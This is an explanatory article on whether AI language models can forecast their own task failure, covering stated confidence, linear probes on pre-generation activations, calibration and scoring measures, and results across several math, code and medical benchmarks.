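# Can AI models forecast their own failure before attempting a task?

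## What does it mean for a model to forecast its own failure?

A self-forecast is an estimate, made before an attempt, of the chance that a particular AI model will succeed at a particular task. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A reliable forecast would let a company send a task to a stronger model or a person instead of paying for an attempt that is likely to fail. Researchers have studied such forecasts since at least 2022, mostly on trivia, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

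*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a software engineer deciding whether to give a bug in a login service to a coding agent, a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Before deciding, she asks a forecasting agent, which can read the code but not run or change it, how likely the coding agent is to succeed. It estimates a 72% chance of success because the issue is clear, the error message points to the problem and the fix follows patterns already in the codebase. A monitoring agent estimates 78% midway through the work. Once the patch is finished, one reviewing agent estimates 92% and another, told to look for bugs, estimates 85%, but the patch fails. In the paper's set-up, all of these agents run on the same underlying model as the coding agent, which makes the 72% estimate a self-forecast.

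One failure can't show that the 72% forecast was wrong, since tasks given a 72% chance of success should still fail about 28 times in 100. Over 100 real tasks, though, the forecasts from GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were far too high. Judging a forecaster takes many outcomes, an agreed definition of success, and a way to score the forecasts. It also helps to know where each forecast came from.

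### Inside the model before it answers

A language model starts from a prompt, which contains the instructions, the question, any files, and the conversation so far. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every token's list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. These intermediate lists are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process to produce the next one.

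A model usually picks each token partly by chance, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At low temperatures the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at high temperatures it picks unlikely tokens more often. So the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on another, even with the same prompt.

The pre-generation state is the model's activations after it has processed the whole prompt but before it has produced any output. Researchers usually take these activations at the end of the prompt. Each token's activations can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so the last position is the only one with access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model with 36 layers, the activations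 at that position are a list of 2,560 numbers at each layer.

Chat software wraps the user's message in special markers, so the last token of the prompt is rarely the last word of the question. The closing markers signal that the model's turn is about to begin. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) read the model's internal state at one of these closing markers, which they selected by searching over markers and layers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, the closing markers include the one that opens the reasoning. The state at that marker comes before both the reasoning and the answer, so a forecast from it has to account for thousands of words of reasoning that the model has not yet written.

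A model's pre-generation state is the same on every attempt at the same prompt, apart from hardware rounding, because chance enters only later, during sampling. The state can therefore carry a task-level signal (information about which tasks the model tends to fail) but not a run-level signal (information about which attempts at a given task will fail). If a model solves a problem six times in ten, the best forecast anyone could read from the state is a 60% chance of success on each attempt.

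### Three places a forecast can come from

The simplest method is to ask the model for a stated forecast, which is one it gives in words or numbers. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show the model a question and a scale of phrases from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain", tell it to reason about its uncertainty, and have it finish with a probability between 0 and 1. This works on any model that takes text, including commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect. But the forecast may not come strictly before the attempt, because the model may write hundreds of tokens before giving its number, and nothing in the prompt prevents it from partly solving the question as it goes. Kaddour and colleagues blocked their forecasting agents from running code for a related reason, since an agent that could try things out might anchor on its own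 partial solution. A shorter version asks the model only whether it can answer correctly, yes or no, and takes the probability it assigns to the token "Yes" as the forecast.

A probe skips the asking. It is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict an outcome from a model's activations. If h is the pre-generation state, the probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

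forecast = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The weights w and the constant b come from examples. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 attempt 444 programming problems, saved the state before each first attempt, and labelled it by whether the code then passed its tests. He fitted the weights on four fifths of the problems and tried them on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits. The probes told passes from failures well above chance.

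A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether it will succeed. It doesn't show that the model uses that information, a caveat that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) makes about its own probes. The researcher's classifier, rather than the model, makes the forecast. Because a probe needs access to activations, nearly all such work uses models with publicly available weights, most of them small.

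Another kind of forecast comes from an outside predictor, which takes only the task as input. It can be very crude. Di Cicco fitted one on prompt length alone, and it still beat guessing, since longer programming problems tend to be harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues used word frequencies. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a richer kind, which combines linguistic features of a prompt with its similarity to other prompts to predict where a model will fail under heavier testing. Predictors like these learn from the model's past results (five answers per prompt in that last case), without examining its internals or asking it anything.

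Privileged self-knowledge is information about a model's own success that an outside predictor reading the same question cannot recover. This research uses the outside predictor as a control because a model's stated odds and its activations both derive from the question, which the outside predictor can also read. The model's advantage over that predictor can be small. When Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would solve a programming problem in five tries, a predictor based on word frequencies came close to the performance of a probe trained on the model's activations.

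### "I know" and "this is true"

The vocabulary goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. Its definitions are still in use, but its results are now of historical interest because today's systems far surpass its largest model, which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

P(True) is a model's confidence in an answer it has already produced. Researchers sampled an answer from the model, showed it back as a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and recorded the probability the model assigned to "True". P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a forecast. The model sees only the question and estimates the probability that it will answer correctly when sampled at temperature 1.

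"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" trained P(IK) on 30 sampled answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", which in effect taught the model to predict two thirds. A value head, an extra output added to the model, produced the estimate at the last token of the question. The researchers trained the whole model along with this head, so the original P(IK) is not quite a probe, because a probe leaves the model unchanged. They also considered having the model state its confidence in steps of ten percent, but dropped the idea after early experiments showed no major gain.

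The 52-billion-parameter version, trained only on trivia questions, separated the new trivia questions it could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC is the chance that a random success received a higher forecast than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On tasks outside its training, the same forecaster scored 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for school mathematics problems and 0.606 for guessing the last word of a passage. Its percentages generalized less well than its ability to rank questions. On the last-word task, it gave nearly every question a low chance of success, and its squared error was well above what forecasting 50% for every question would have produced.

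P(IK) also changed with the prompt. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. P(IK) therefore looks like a forecast for this model with this prompt, rather than a fixed estimate of the question's difficulty. But Kadavath and colleagues noted that the model might be learning how hard questions are in general, and their evidence against that was modest.

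Later work uses these names slightly differently. Yang and colleagues use "P(True)" for the yes-or-no question about a task the model has not attempted, which is closer to P(IK) in the 2022 terms. Kaddour and colleagues extend P(IK) to agents as P(IS), "probability that I succeed", and define it relative to the information the forecaster has, which may be the task description, half the work, or the finished patch.

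The forecast doesn't necessarily improve as that information grows. In one of their tasks, which involved a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the agent that saw only the task gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was getting the exact name of an internal setting right. The agent that saw the finished patch found the logic sound and gave 82%, but the patch failed.

### What counts as success

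Suppose a model gets a certain mathematics problem right on 30% of attempts. What should a good forecast say? That depends on the target, and Lugoloobi and colleagues set out four that researchers use:

- The success rate is the share of repeated attempts that come out right, here 0.3.
- Greedy success concerns a single answer for which the software always takes the likeliest token. The outcome is then fixed, right every time or wrong every time, and the 30% doesn't reveal which.
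- Majority vote, or maj@k, takes k answers and submits the commonest.
- Pass@k counts the task as solved if at least one of k answers is right.

Forecasts of 30% and 83% can both be correct for the same model and problem if the first is for a single attempt and the second is for at least one success in five. For independent attempts with success rate p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 83% for five attempts at 30%. Pass@k assumes that somebody can identify the right answer among the k, which is easy with a test suite and often impossible without one. Majority voting over the same five attempts succeeds much less often, and its success rate depends on whether the wrong answers agree. If every wrong attempt gives the same answer, the right answer needs three votes and wins 16% of the time. If no two wrong attempts agree, two votes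 are enough, and the right answer wins 47% of the time before counting ties.

None of these targets is quite the same as knowledge, because a model can be right by guessing. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

Forecasts are calibrated if tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed 70% of the time. Yang and colleagues, at Appier AI Research and National Taiwan University, distinguish two kinds of calibration. Most earlier work checked a model's confidence against the correctness of a single sampled answer, which they call response calibration. They propose capability calibration, which compares confidence with the model's success rate across many attempts at the same question.

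Let s be the forecast for one question, μ the success rate, and C the outcome of one attempt, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Squared error against a single attempt is (s − C)², and squared error against the success rate is (s − μ)². Averaged over attempts, the former expands to s² − 2sμ + μ, because C² is the same as C when C is 0 or 1. The latter expands to s² − 2sμ + μ². Subtract, and what remains is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is exactly the variance of the outcome. Averaging over all the questions in a test gives their theorem:

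capability loss = expected response loss − variance of correctness

On a question with μ = 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has a capability loss of zero, but its average loss when scored on single attempts is 0.24, all of it due to chance in the sampling. A forecast of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33 on single attempts. Subtracting the same 0.24 leaves 0.09, the square of the forecast's real error of 0.3.

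This matters somewhat less for forecasts made in advance than the theorem first suggests. Yang and colleagues prove that the two losses have different ideal forecasts, but the ideal for response calibration is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, which only someone who has seen the answer can forecast. A forecaster who sees only the question cannot affect the variance term, so the same number, μ, minimizes both losses. Scoring on one attempt per question still adds noise. When Yang and colleagues compared three forecasting methods across 21 pairings of model and dataset, they found six where this noise could change which method came out best.

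Randomness in the outcome of a single attempt causes larger errors when the forecast has to cover many attempts. On a set of 500 competition problems, a score that copied the outcome of one attempt by Qwen3-8B predicted success within 64 attempts with a mean squared error of 0.154, because a single miss became a prediction that all 64 would fail. A probe trained on success rates had an error of 0.013. On harder problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest, with only four attempts allowed, the copied outcome had a lower error than the probe (0.099 against 0.139), so an imperfect forecast of the success rate isn't always more accurate than the outcome of one attempt.

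Success rates are estimates. Yang and colleagues used 100 attempts per question, which gives a standard error of 5 percentage points when the true rate is one half. Lugoloobi and colleagues could run 50 attempts with their smaller models but only five with the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Five attempts give a standard error of 22 points at the same true rate, so some of a probe's measured error comes from error in the labels.

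### Scoring the forecasts

Four tasks are enough to show how the common measures work and how their results can differ. A forecaster gives the odds in the second column. The model then succeeds on tasks A and C and fails on B and D.

| Task | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Forecast minus 0.25 | New squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.1225 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
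| C | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.3025 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.1225 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 0.5 | 0.2125 |

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. AUROC measures it as the share of success-failure pairs in which the success got the higher odds. Here, two successes (A and C) and two failures (B and D) make four pairs. A got higher odds than both failures, while C got higher odds than D but lower odds than B. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

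Overconfidence is the amount by which the average forecast exceeds the actual success rate. Here it is 0.75 minus 0.5, or 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, and lower is better. Here it is 0.275, which is poor, because forecasting 50% for every task without seeing any of them would have scored 0.25.

Subtracting 0.25 from every forecast makes the average forecast match the success rate, which removes the overconfidence. The Brier score drops by 0.0625, the square of the 0.25 removed, to 0.2125, which is better than the flat 50% forecast. AUROC is still 0.75 because the order hasn't changed, and B is still above C. Fixing that pair would take new information about B or C, since no adjustment that keeps higher forecasts higher can reorder them. Such adjustments can therefore repair calibration after the forecasts are made, but not discrimination.

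This correction is called recalibration, and researchers have better methods for it than subtracting a constant. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from forecasts to observed success. Isotonic regression fits the best curve that never goes down. Yang and colleagues applied isotonic regression to stated forecasts from the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on trivia questions. The raw forecasts had a Brier score of 0.272, hardly better than the 0.275 expected from random numbers. Their expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and success across groups of forecasts, was 0.322. Recalibration reduced this error to 0.038 and the Brier score to 0.184, but the rank correlation between forecasts and success rates stayed at about 0.34.

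Recalibration is also a useful test of apparent improvements. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewers of finished patches to look for bugs, GPT-5.2-Codex became better calibrated but no better at distinguishing patches that worked from patches that failed. Its AUROC did not improve, and its confidence dropped by nearly the same amount on working patches (0.11) as on failing ones (0.12). Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt.

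Recalibration requires a record of outcomes on similar tasks, since a correction learned on trivia may be wrong for code. It also requires that the original forecasts tend to be higher for tasks the model completes than for tasks it fails. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting work averaged 99% on tasks where it succeeded 22% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.53. Scaling those forecasts down would make their average match the success rate, but would barely help identify which tasks the model was about to fail.

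## Can success be read from a model's internal state before it answers?

A small open model's internal state before it answers usually predicts success fairly well. On competition mathematics, a linear probe on this state typically reaches an AUROC of about 0.85. But a predictor that only counts the words in the question reaches about 0.77 on the same problems, so the activations add some information, but not a great deal. Results are similar on code and weaker on medical exam questions. No tests on frontier commercial models are public.

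### Building a probe

The recipe is short, but a careless version of almost any step can make a probe look better than it is.

Lugoloobi and colleagues first had each model answer each problem several times, then extracted the final answers with a program and compared them with the reference answer. They labeled each problem with either the model's success rate or a 1 or 0 showing, for example, whether the majority vote over five answers was right.

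The researchers saved the pre-generation activations at every layer for each of the closing markers after the question. The last marker has access to the most text, but a linear probe can't necessarily extract everything a position contains. In practice, the best position is sometimes a few tokens earlier.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights w that bring its forecasts p close to the labels y. For labels of 1 and 0, the fit minimizes

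−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the training problems. The first part grows when the probe is confident and wrong. The second part, called regularization, penalizes large weights, and α sets how heavily. For success rates, Lugoloobi and colleagues used ridge regression, which has the same penalty but minimizes squared error.

The penalty matters because the probe has more weights than training problems. Di Cicco trained on about 355 problems at a time, with 2,560 numbers per activation. With that many weights, some set of them will almost always separate the passes from the failures perfectly, even with shuffled labels. Such a probe has memorized its training set and will be useless on new problems.

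The next step is choosing the layer, which is easy to get wrong. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 28 layers. Combined with about five closing tokens and the eight values of α that Lugoloobi and colleagues tried, that makes over a thousand candidate probes. The best of a thousand scores is partly luck, so it overstates how well that probe will do on new problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore chose the probe using validation problems held out from training, and reported its score on separate test problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the chosen probe scored 0.891 in validation and 0.846 on the test. Some drops were much larger. For GPT-OSS-20B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, one score fell from 0.921 in validation to 0.629 on the test.

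Di Cicco had only 444 problems, too few to set aside a large validation set, so he used nested cross-validation:

1. Put a random fifth of the problems aside as the test set.
2. Split the rest into five parts. For every combination of layer and α, train on four parts and score on the fifth, rotating until each part has had its turn.
3. Refit the best combination on all of the non-test problems and score it once on the test set.
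4. Repeat the whole procedure with a new random split, 50 times in all.

Of the eight layers he saved, layer 30 scored best 16 times and layer 29 13 times. All eight scored within about 0.005 of each other in cross-validation, so the choice of layer made little difference.

Lugoloobi and colleagues calibrated the chosen probe by fitting Platt scaling on the validation problems, then ran it once on the test set.

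Other designs may extract more than a linear probe on one token. *IntroLM* (2026) reports that a classifier on the final prompt state does worse than a version of the model adapted for the job, and attributes this to training having shaped that state for producing text rather than judging difficulty. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026) finds that attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each prompt token, consistently beat linear ones on five models of up to 9 billion parameters.

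### Results on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues published the broadest set of results in February 2026. They compared each probe with two predictors that use only the prompt's text, fitted and tuned in the same way. One uses the number of words in the prompt. The other uses TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears and gives more weight to words that few prompts contain. The mathematics figures below are averages over three test sets (MATH, GSM8K and the 2025 AIME). The code figures are for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, and count a problem as solved if any of five attempts passes.

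| Model | Definition of success | Probe AUROC | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Greedy | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Majority of 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Greedy | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Majority of 5 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Greedy | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority of 5 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
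| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | Majority of 5 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | Majority of 5 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high | Majority of 5 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| **Code** | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Any of 5 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Any of 5 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Any of 5 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe does best in nearly every comparison, but I would not rely on the differences between the mathematics rows. The 2025 AIME has only 30 problems but makes up a third of each average. Qwen2.5-1.5B got one of them right by majority vote, so a third of the weight in its 0.85 average depends on where the probe ranked that problem. The paper also concludes that greedy answers are generally easier to forecast than majority votes, citing scores of 0.84 and 0.76 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On the 5,000 MATH test problems,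 that model's scores are almost identical, at 0.837 and 0.838. The gap comes mainly from the AIME, where the model got two greedy answers right.

The results on MATH alone are a better guide. For majority votes, the probes on the two Qwen2.5-Math models and GPT-OSS-20B scored between 0.838 and 0.855, while predictors based on word frequencies scored between 0.761 and 0.783. Both kinds of predictor did worse on GSM8K, but the probe's lead was often larger. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe scored 0.784 and the word-frequency predictor scored 0.568.

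On code, word frequencies predict success almost as well as the probe for the two Qwen2.5-Coder models and slightly better for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, though a difference of 0.02 on 341 test problems could easily be chance. Word frequencies probably do well because LiveCodeBench takes its problems from a few contest websites, each with its own phrasing and typical difficulty, so a problem's vocabulary is a good clue to how hard it is. Success was harder to forecast for GPT-OSS-20B, which solves over three quarters of these problems. Its probes scored between 0.67 and 0.71, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for length.

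Di Cicco examined the length problem more closely in a June 2026 study. His probe on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 reached an AUROC of 0.881 on LiveCodeBench, and prompt length alone reached 0.657. To find out how much of the 0.881 came from length, he fitted a straight line from prompt length to each of the 2,560 numbers in the activation, subtracted the line's prediction, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe reached 0.842. Subtracting a straight line can't remove a curved relationship, but he also fitted three kinds of non-linear model to length alone, and none beat 0.657.

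So the probe picks up more than length. It's less clear that it picks up more than vocabulary, because Di Cicco didn't test word frequencies, which predicted success well on the same benchmark for other models. He also cut off every attempt at 1,024 tokens. A longer solution would normally fail its tests, so the probe may partly be predicting how much the model will write. His margin of error, ±0.008, reflects only how the score varies across random splits of the same 444 problems, and the score could change more on a different set.

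### Before a chain of thought

Much of the interest in these forecasts concerns models that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering, because an early warning would save the most computation there. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) tested two ordinary chat models prompted to reason in steps, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each model, it used sets of 10,000 training and 1,000 test problems built from three sources of mathematics questions, with equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing gets 50%. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear model. The outside predictor was BERT, an older and much smaller language model that is good at classifying text.

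| Model | Problems | Probe accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 60.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Olympiad | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chinese school exams | 69.1% | 66.2% |
| Mistral-7B | AQuA | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Olympiad | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chinese school exams | 67.1% | 65.5% |

The probe leads in all six rows, by 1.6 to 7.3 points. With 1,000 test problems, the smaller leads could be due to chance. The layer-by-layer scores also come from the test set, so reporting the best of 33 layers probably overstates the probe's performance a little. The Mistral labels contain errors too, because GPT-4o mini graded all the Mistral answers, and on the Llama test sets it agreed with human graders 91% to 95% of the time.

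Afzal and colleagues then gave the probe activations from later in the reasoning. For Llama-3.1-8B on the olympiad problems, this didn't help. The probe's accuracy was 76.4% before the first word and 75.9% at the end of the full chain of thought. On the school exams it rose by less than two points, and on AQuA by about nine. So for some kinds of problem, the information about the outcome that this sort of probe can detect is already present before the model starts.

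*Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher numbers for dedicated reasoning models. Linear classifiers applied to the model's internal state at the last prompt token separated solved from unsolved competition problems with 97% to 99% accuracy for four models, including GPT-OSS-20B and two models with 32 billion parameters. Predictions based only on which contest a problem came from were 63% to 67% accurate, and those based on surface features such as length and notation were 56% to 72% accurate.

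I don't think the 97% to 99% figures are strong evidence. There were about 120 problems, and GPT-OSS-20B solved about three quarters of them, so only around 30 failures were available to train and test a classifier with thousands of weights. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested within larger sets, accuracy was 70% to 89% on GSM8K and 77% to 94% on LiveCodeBench. They acknowledge that the signal may partly reflect how hard the questions are in general.

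Accuracy is also a slippery measure when a model succeeds much more often than it fails. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, report about 75% accuracy at predicting correct answers to factual questions across six models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, a classifier on its hidden states got 76%, but predicting "correct" every time would have got 70%. (They read the activations at the first output token, so this isn't strictly a forecast either.)

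### Hard for people and hard for the model

A probe could score well just by recognizing problems that everybody finds hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues could check this on problems from the AMC, a set of American school math contests, because many students had already attempted them. The difficulty ratings come from item response theory, which estimates problem difficulty and student ability together. In the theory's simplest form, a student of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability σ(θ − b), so a problem gets a high rating if even able students miss it.

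One set of probes was trained to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's own success rate, both using activations from the same prompts. The scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the predicted order matches the true order and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B low | GPT-OSS-20B medium | GPT-OSS-20B high |
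|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word frequencies | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Model's success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model's success rate, word frequencies | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |

A language model's activations predict students' success on a problem better than they predict the model's own success. Part of the gap is probably noise in the labels. GPT-OSS-20B made only five attempts per problem, so its success rate can take just six values, and at the high setting it solves most problems every time, which leaves many ties. But predictions for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem, still only reached 0.64, so noise can't explain the whole gap. One model's failures also seem more idiosyncratic than the average of many students' failures.

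Word frequencies also predict human difficulty well. The probe beats them by 0.09 to 0.15 on human difficulty and by 0.15 to 0.19 on the model's success, so activations help somewhat more with the model's success, which is the harder target. Lugoloobi and colleagues also found that the probe predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the students' ratings did at every reasoning setting. So the probe can't just be recovering the human rating, although it could still be detecting what is hard for language models in general.

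Earlier work had already established that human difficulty is easy to find. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) sorted olympiad-style problems into difficulty levels with a linear probe on the last token. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, probed 60 models of up to 72 billion parameters and got rank correlations of up to 0.88 for the AMC and 0.81 for programming contests. On GSM8K, where the difficulty ratings came from other language models' results instead of people's, the best figure was 0.58. (GSM8K problems are also much easier and more alike, so the source of the ratings may not be the only reason.)

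Results improved slowly with model size. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the curve 1 − ρ = C · N^(−a), where ρ is the rank correlation and N is the number of parameters. For the AMC, they found a = 0.045, so a model ten times larger closes about a tenth of the remaining gap to a perfect correlation. For GSM8K, whose ratings are machine-derived, it closes less than a twentieth.

They also tested whether the difficulty direction affects what a model does, which a probe alone can't show. They added multiples of the probe's weights to the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as it answered MATH problems. Pushing toward "easy" raised its accuracy, shortened its answers, and kept some of them from repeating endlessly. Pushing toward "hard" mostly lowered accuracy. So the direction influences this small model's output, but the experiment doesn't show that the model normally uses it to estimate its chances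 of success.

### The effect of longer reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B has low, medium and high reasoning settings, which control how much it writes before answering. As the setting went from low to high, its accuracy on MATH rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the average AUROC of the linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This would be a problem if it held generally, because forecasts would get worse as attempts took more compute.

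The individual test sets tell a more mixed story. The average covers the first three rows here, and the AMC is separate.

| Test set | Problems | Failures at high setting | AUROC low | AUROC medium | AUROC high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | about 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | about 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 2,975 | about 485 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

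The probe's score did not change on MATH, the largest set. Most of the fall in the average comes from the AIME, where GPT-OSS-20B failed only two problems at the high setting. Pairing each of those failures with each of the 28 successes gives 56 pairs, and the probe ranked 21 of them correctly. Without the AIME, the average falls from 0.81 to 0.77.

When Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, the average at the high setting partly recovered, from 0.64 to 0.76. They suggest that longer reasoning leaves the information in the activations but in a form that a linear probe can't read. But the results give little evidence for this. The network beat the linear probe only on the AIME (0.858 against 0.375), and that gain rests on the same two problems. The network did worse on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680), and when the target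 was the success rate on the AMC, its rank correlation dropped to 0.11.

The decline on the AMC is harder to dismiss because it involves nearly 3,000 problems and hundreds of failures, and it appears in both the AUROC and the rank correlation with success rates. A comparison of four models built on Qwen2.5-7B found a similar pattern. On MATH, the probe scored 0.838 for the ordinary chat version and 0.739 for the one trained to reason at length.

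To explain why longer reasoning might make the outcome harder to foresee, Lugoloobi and colleagues point to how much the model writes. GPT-OSS-20B writes more on problems that people find hard, including ones it solves reliably, and this tendency gets stronger at higher reasoning settings. They argue that reasoning amplifies the model's sense of how hard a problem is for people, which no longer matches its own chance of failing. But the correlation between length and human difficulty concerns what the model writes afterwards, and doesn't really explain why its state before writing would become less informative.

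I find two simpler explanations more convincing. First, with longer reasoning, more of what decides the outcome happens after the probe measures the model's state. A mistake or a lucky idea 3,000 words into the reasoning can't be in the pre-generation state. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for code, where a model may have to start on a problem before the difficulty becomes apparent. Second, extra reasoning fixes the predictable failures first, so the remaining failures have less in common and are harder for any predictor to identify. Results from word frequencies fit this second explanation, because their AUROC on the AMC also fell, from 0.692 to 0.625, even though they don't depend on the model's activations.

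The effect isn't universal, and neither explanation implies that it should be. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 3.5 4B with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning on, the model wrote about eight times as much. The probe's AUROC hardly changed on medical licensing questions from MedQA (0.594 to 0.572), rose slightly on medical entrance questions from MedMCQA (0.611 to 0.645), and rose a lot on reasoning puzzles from BBH (0.735 to 0.828). A classifier that read only the text of the BBH questions improved by almost the same amount, from 0.714 to 0.805. Presumably reasoning fixed the scattered mistakes on BBH and left failures concentrated in recognizable types of puzzle.

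### Larger and newer models

*HARISSA* (September 2026) also provides the best available evidence on whether the signal persists in newer and somewhat larger models. Alkiek and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen 3.5 with reasoning switched off.

| Model | MedQA accuracy | AUROC on MedQA | AUROC on MedMCQA | AUROC on BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 45.6% | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.702 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 78.8% | 0.679 | 0.702 | 0.785 |
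| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 0.650 | 0.681 | 0.824 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 88.4% | 0.745 | 0.727 | 0.830 |

The largest model is the easiest to forecast on all three sets, even though it fails least often. That is mildly encouraging, but each figure comes from a single run. The figures also reflect more than probing, because the researchers first fine-tuned each model so that its activations would predict its success. For the 4B model, they also report probes on the unmodified version, which show that fine-tuning raised the figures by 0.01 to 0.05.

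The medical scores are lower than the mathematics ones, partly because a model that doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question can still guess it, and no forecaster can predict a lucky guess. Alkiek and colleagues also point out that the difficulty of a BBH puzzle is visible in the question, while a medical question can look ordinary but depend on one fact the model doesn't know. On MedQA, a probe on the end of the model's written answer scored 0.83, compared with 0.63 before the model answered (averaged over the two modes of the 4B model).

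Results from two other recent small models are in the same range. On MedQA, the probe scored 0.611 for both Gemma 4 E4B and Cogito v1 8B. On BBH, it scored 0.878 for Gemma and 0.753 for Cogito.

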